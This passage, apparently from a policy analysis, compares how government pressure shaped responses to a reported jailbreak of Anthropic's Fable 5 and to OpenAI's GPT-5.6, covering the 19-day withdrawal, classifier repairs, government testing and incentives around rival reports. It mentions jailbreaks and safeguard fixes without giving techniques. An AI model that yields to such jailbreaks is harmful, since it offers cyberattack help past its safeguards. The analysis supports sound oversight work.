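| What the government did | Reported a jailbreak | Restricted the model by directive | Asked for a limited preview |
| Time off general release | None reported | 19 days | 13 days |
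| Known repair | Several changes to the safeguards | New classifier for one technique | Fixes for reported jailbreaks |
| Government check before wide release | UK AISI could not verify the final safeguards | CAISI tested old and new safeguards | CAISI ran tests of unknown scope |

Government pressure kept Fable 5 offline for 19 days, so nobody could use the jailbreak while Anthropic worked on the repair. In 2025, OpenAI fixed ChatGPT Agent within one business day without being compelled to, but its customers were using the vulnerable product until then. The Fable 5 repair may have been just as quick, since Anthropic does not say when the new classifier was ready and some of the delay probably came from negotiation.

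The pause was disruptive because the directive cut off everyone who used the model for ordinary work, as well as security staff who used it to find flaws in their own systems. A narrower order could have required Anthropic to block only cybersecurity requests until CAISI had tested a fix. The Commerce Department had no obvious power to issue such an order, which is one of the better arguments for a statute.

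There is little sign that government pressure produced deeper repairs. Anthropic restructured its classifiers in 2025 after voluntary testing, a more thorough response than the one it made under the directive. A company trying to get its product back on sale has a strong incentive to do whatever will satisfy officials soonest. Unless officials require the model to pass a harder test before release, that will often be a narrow fix for the flaw they already know about.

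Once the US government could block a release, developers seem to have given testers more access, at least at first, although some opponents of compulsion expect the opposite. Anthropic promised earlier access to both models and safeguards, and OpenAI sent experts to Washington. But neither company was really free to refuse, and companies may be less candid under threat than these two were in the daily contact they had described in 2025. Engineers who think a half-finished safeguard could lead to a recall may wait longer before showing it to anyone.

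Anthropic published an unusually detailed account of the jailbreak, its comparison tests and the cost of the repair, partly because it had to explain the shutdown to its customers, while the government published almost nothing. Representative Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the committee that questioned Kessler, complained that officials increasingly make major policy through private letters to single companies instead of rules that apply to everyone. Kessler replied to another member that he did not think more regulation meant more national security.

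Two cases cannot show how developers in general would respond. They happened in the same month, under the same government and over the same kind of risk. The second was not independent, since OpenAI could see what had happened to Anthropic. Both companies already had among the strongest safeguards in the industry and had worked with government testers for almost two years. A much better test of compulsion would be to use it on a developer that ignores reports, as xAI appears to have done with one in 2025, but the government has not tried this.

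Nobody knows what would have happened without government pressure. Anthropic would probably have fixed Amazon's jailbreak anyway, as it fixed most of those that testers reported in 2025. OpenAI was still testing GPT-5.6 when the government asked it to wait. There is no public evidence that the delay prevented an attack in either case.

The Fable 5 case may also change how companies report faults in one another's models. Amazon's report led to the worldwide withdrawal of a model made by a company that is both its partner and its competitor. Amazon may have acted in good faith, but any developer can now see that a well-timed report might take a rival's model off the market. Officials who receive such a report will need to reproduce the jailbreak and judge its severity independently before acting. Outsiders cannot tell whether officials did so in June.

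This kind of pressure also depends on the developer still controlling the model. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 because it ran on computers that Anthropic and its cloud partners controlled. Moonshot could not have done the same with Kimi K3 after releasing the weights, even under a government directive.
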